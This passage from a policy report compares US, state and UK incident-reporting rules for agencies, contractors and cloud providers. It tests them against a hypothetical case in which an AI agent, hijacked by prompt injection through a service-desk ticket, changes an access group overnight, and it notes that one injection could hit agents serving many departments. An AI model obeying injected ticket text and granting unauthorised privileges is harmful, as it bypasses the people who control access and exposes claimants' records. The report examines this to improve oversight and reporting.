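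A similar rule for most other agencies was close to final in October 2026. It would apply to contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, the sensitive but not secret category that GenAI.mil is approved to hold. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that contractors would have 72 hours from discovery to report unauthorised access to this information. An earlier draft gave them eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. Procurement lawyers thought the final rule could come as soon as the end of 2026 and would probably come before the end of President Trump's term.

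Some contractors still consider 72 hours too short, and the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days. Others complain that agencies don't always mark controlled information clearly, so a contractor may not know it holds any. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that contractors would apparently have to report to separate contacts at each agency rather than one central office.

The rule might not cover the overnight change, because nobody opened any controlled information. If the employer did open claimants' records, the difference between the deadlines could matter. A contractor that discovers this at 8 am on Monday has until 8 am on Thursday to tell the agency, whose own one-hour deadline starts only when its security team identifies the incident. CISA might not hear until Thursday morning, even though nobody missed a deadline. An agency that lets a contractor run an agent with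 write access should ask for a shorter deadline in the contract.

Contractors would also have to follow NIST's security standard for controlled information, SP 800-171, which includes least privilege. A contractor that fails to meet cybersecurity requirements may face penalties under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment. An agent that has 40 write permissions but needs only two could therefore create legal trouble for a contractor even if no attack occurs.

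Since May 2026, agencies have also had to follow new OMB rules on logs. PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, reports that the rules apply to systems that third parties run for agencies. Logs must record changes to privileges, among other things, and remain searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve. Such a log would show the change to the payments group, but not necessarily the ticket that led to it.

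### Cloud providers

FedRAMP's procedures have required providers of approved cloud services to tell affected agencies and FedRAMP within an hour of identifying an incident, and to tell CISA too for most suspected attacks. The short deadline helps when an attacker gets into the provider's service.

It is less useful when the agency's agent misuses a provider service that is working normally. A cloud provider that hosts the model may see only text going in and tool calls coming out. The group change happens in the agency's directory, and only the agency can tell that the change was wrong. An agency therefore can't rely on its cloud provider to detect hijacked agents.

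### State and local governments

States run many American benefits agencies, as well as unemployment insurance. FISMA's incident reporting rules don't apply to state governments as such, and states report incidents to CISA voluntarily. CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule would require reports from governments that serve at least 50,000 people.

Texas law already requires state agencies and local governments to report certain incidents to the state within 48 hours, mainly breaches of sensitive personal information and ransomware. Florida requires local governments to report serious cyber incidents within 48 hours and ransomware within 12. In both states, a single change to an access group that a technician reversed by morning would probably not have to be reported.

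New York's 2025 law covers a broader range of incidents. It gives local governments 72 hours to report events on a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of systems or information. A county benefits office might therefore have to report the overnight change in New York but not in Texas.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no direct equivalent of FISMA. Its government departments, like companies, must follow data protection law, which has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches and the same low-risk exception as the EU's GDPR. The overnight change would probably not require a report, for the same reasons as at the insurer.

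Departments must also report significant cyber incidents to the centre of government and the NCSC under the government's internal security policy. This lets officials coordinate a response, but the requirement is an administrative instruction, not a statutory duty to the public or Parliament.

The UK's main cyber security regulations, from 2018, cover providers of essential services such as energy, transport and health care. They apply to NHS hospital trusts but not to central government departments. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend them to data centres, larger managed service providers (companies that run IT for others) and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. These organisations would have to give both their regulator and the NCSC an initial warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report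 within 72. Most of these duties would begin only when ministers bring them into force through further regulations.

The bill as introduced also leaves out central government departments. Ministers instead promised to hold departments to equivalent standards through a government action plan, published in January 2026. That may work, since ministers can give departments orders without a statute. But no independent regulator can fine a department that ignores the plan.

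If an outside company ran a British department's service desk, the bill could legally require that company to report a hijacked agent even if the department had no such duty. One brief group change probably wouldn't be significant enough to report, but it could be if the company used the same agent for ten departments and one injection worked on all of them.

### What the public learns

Reports to CISA and notices to Congress do not have to become public, and the notices can contain sensitive or classified details. OMB publishes yearly figures on federal incidents and some information about the major ones, but it includes ordinary incidents only in totals. Even if the benefits agency reported the overnight change, the public would probably never learn of it.

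Reporting on federal incidents in 2026 shows that agencies may disclose little even about serious ones. None of these incidents is known to have involved a hijacked AI agent.

- The firearms bureau, ATF, investigated a "major" incident after a ransomware group claimed responsibility. It said that the affected system was separate from its main network but not whether anyone had stolen data, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *ATF investigating ‘major’ cyber incident after ransomware group claim*.
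- DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*, learned of an incident at the Agriculture Department from an email. It was unclear who was responsible or whether data had left.
- The Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline in November and gave affected financial institutions more time to file their own reports. It didn't disclose what the attackers might have seen, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*.

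Some of this silence is reasonable. Investigators may not know for weeks what an attacker took, and an early announcement can warn the attacker or reveal a weakness the agency hasn't fixed. But a listed company must tell the public about a material incident, and federal agencies have no comparable general duty.

Congress is supposed to make up for this, but it depends on agencies to notify it of incidents promptly. In the Homeland Security case, a senator spoke publicly about the intrusion around the start of July, and a House committee then asked for details (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House committee wants details on DHS network hack*). The Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, has since begun reviewing this and other incidents. A person familiar with the review expected the office to report that the department notified Congress late (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Watchdog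 to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*).

Claimants may learn more than the general public. If an agency's risk assessment calls for it, the agency must notify people affected by a breach of their personal information without unreasonable delay. But if an attacker caused an AI agent to wrongly change a claimant's record, she might receive only a notice about her benefits that doesn't mention the attacker.

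Secrecy also limits what researchers can conclude from the lack of published cases of hijacked government agents. An agency could have reported several hijackings to CISA without anyone outside government finding out.

### Private and public duties compared

The last column shows how each rule would apply to the overnight change if it had happened at an organisation or on a system the rule covers.

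| Who reports | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Public? | Overnight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private** | | | | | |
| US listed company | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days from deciding it is material | SEC | Yes | No |
| US insurer | Unauthorised access, disruption or misuse | Typically 72 hours from determining it happened | State insurance regulator | Generally not | In some states |
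| US company holding certain personal data | Usually, unauthorised acquisition of the data | Often 30 to 60 days | People affected, often the state attorney general | Often | Probably not |
| US critical infrastructure company, once CIRCIA's rule is final | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA | No | Probably not |
| EU financial firm | Major technology incident | 4 hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Financial regulator | Not automatically | Probably |
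| EU company holding personal data | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority; people affected if risk is high | Not automatically | Probably not |
| **Public bodies and contractors** | | | | | |
| US federal civilian agency | Incident that may have compromised a system | 1 hour from identification | CISA | No | Probably |
| US federal agency | Major incident | 1 hour from determination; 7 days for Congress | CISA and OMB; Congress and inspector general | Not automatically | Probably not |
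| US defence contractor | Actual or potential adverse effect on a covered system | 72 hours from discovery | Defense Department | No | Probably |
| Other US contractor, under the proposed rule | Unauthorised access to controlled information | 72 hours from discovery | The agency concerned | No | Probably not |
| Cloud provider with FedRAMP approval | Incident affecting its service | 1 hour from identification | Agencies and FedRAMP, usually CISA | No | Only if its own service was affected |
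| UK government department | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection regulator; people affected if risk is high | Not automatically | Probably not |
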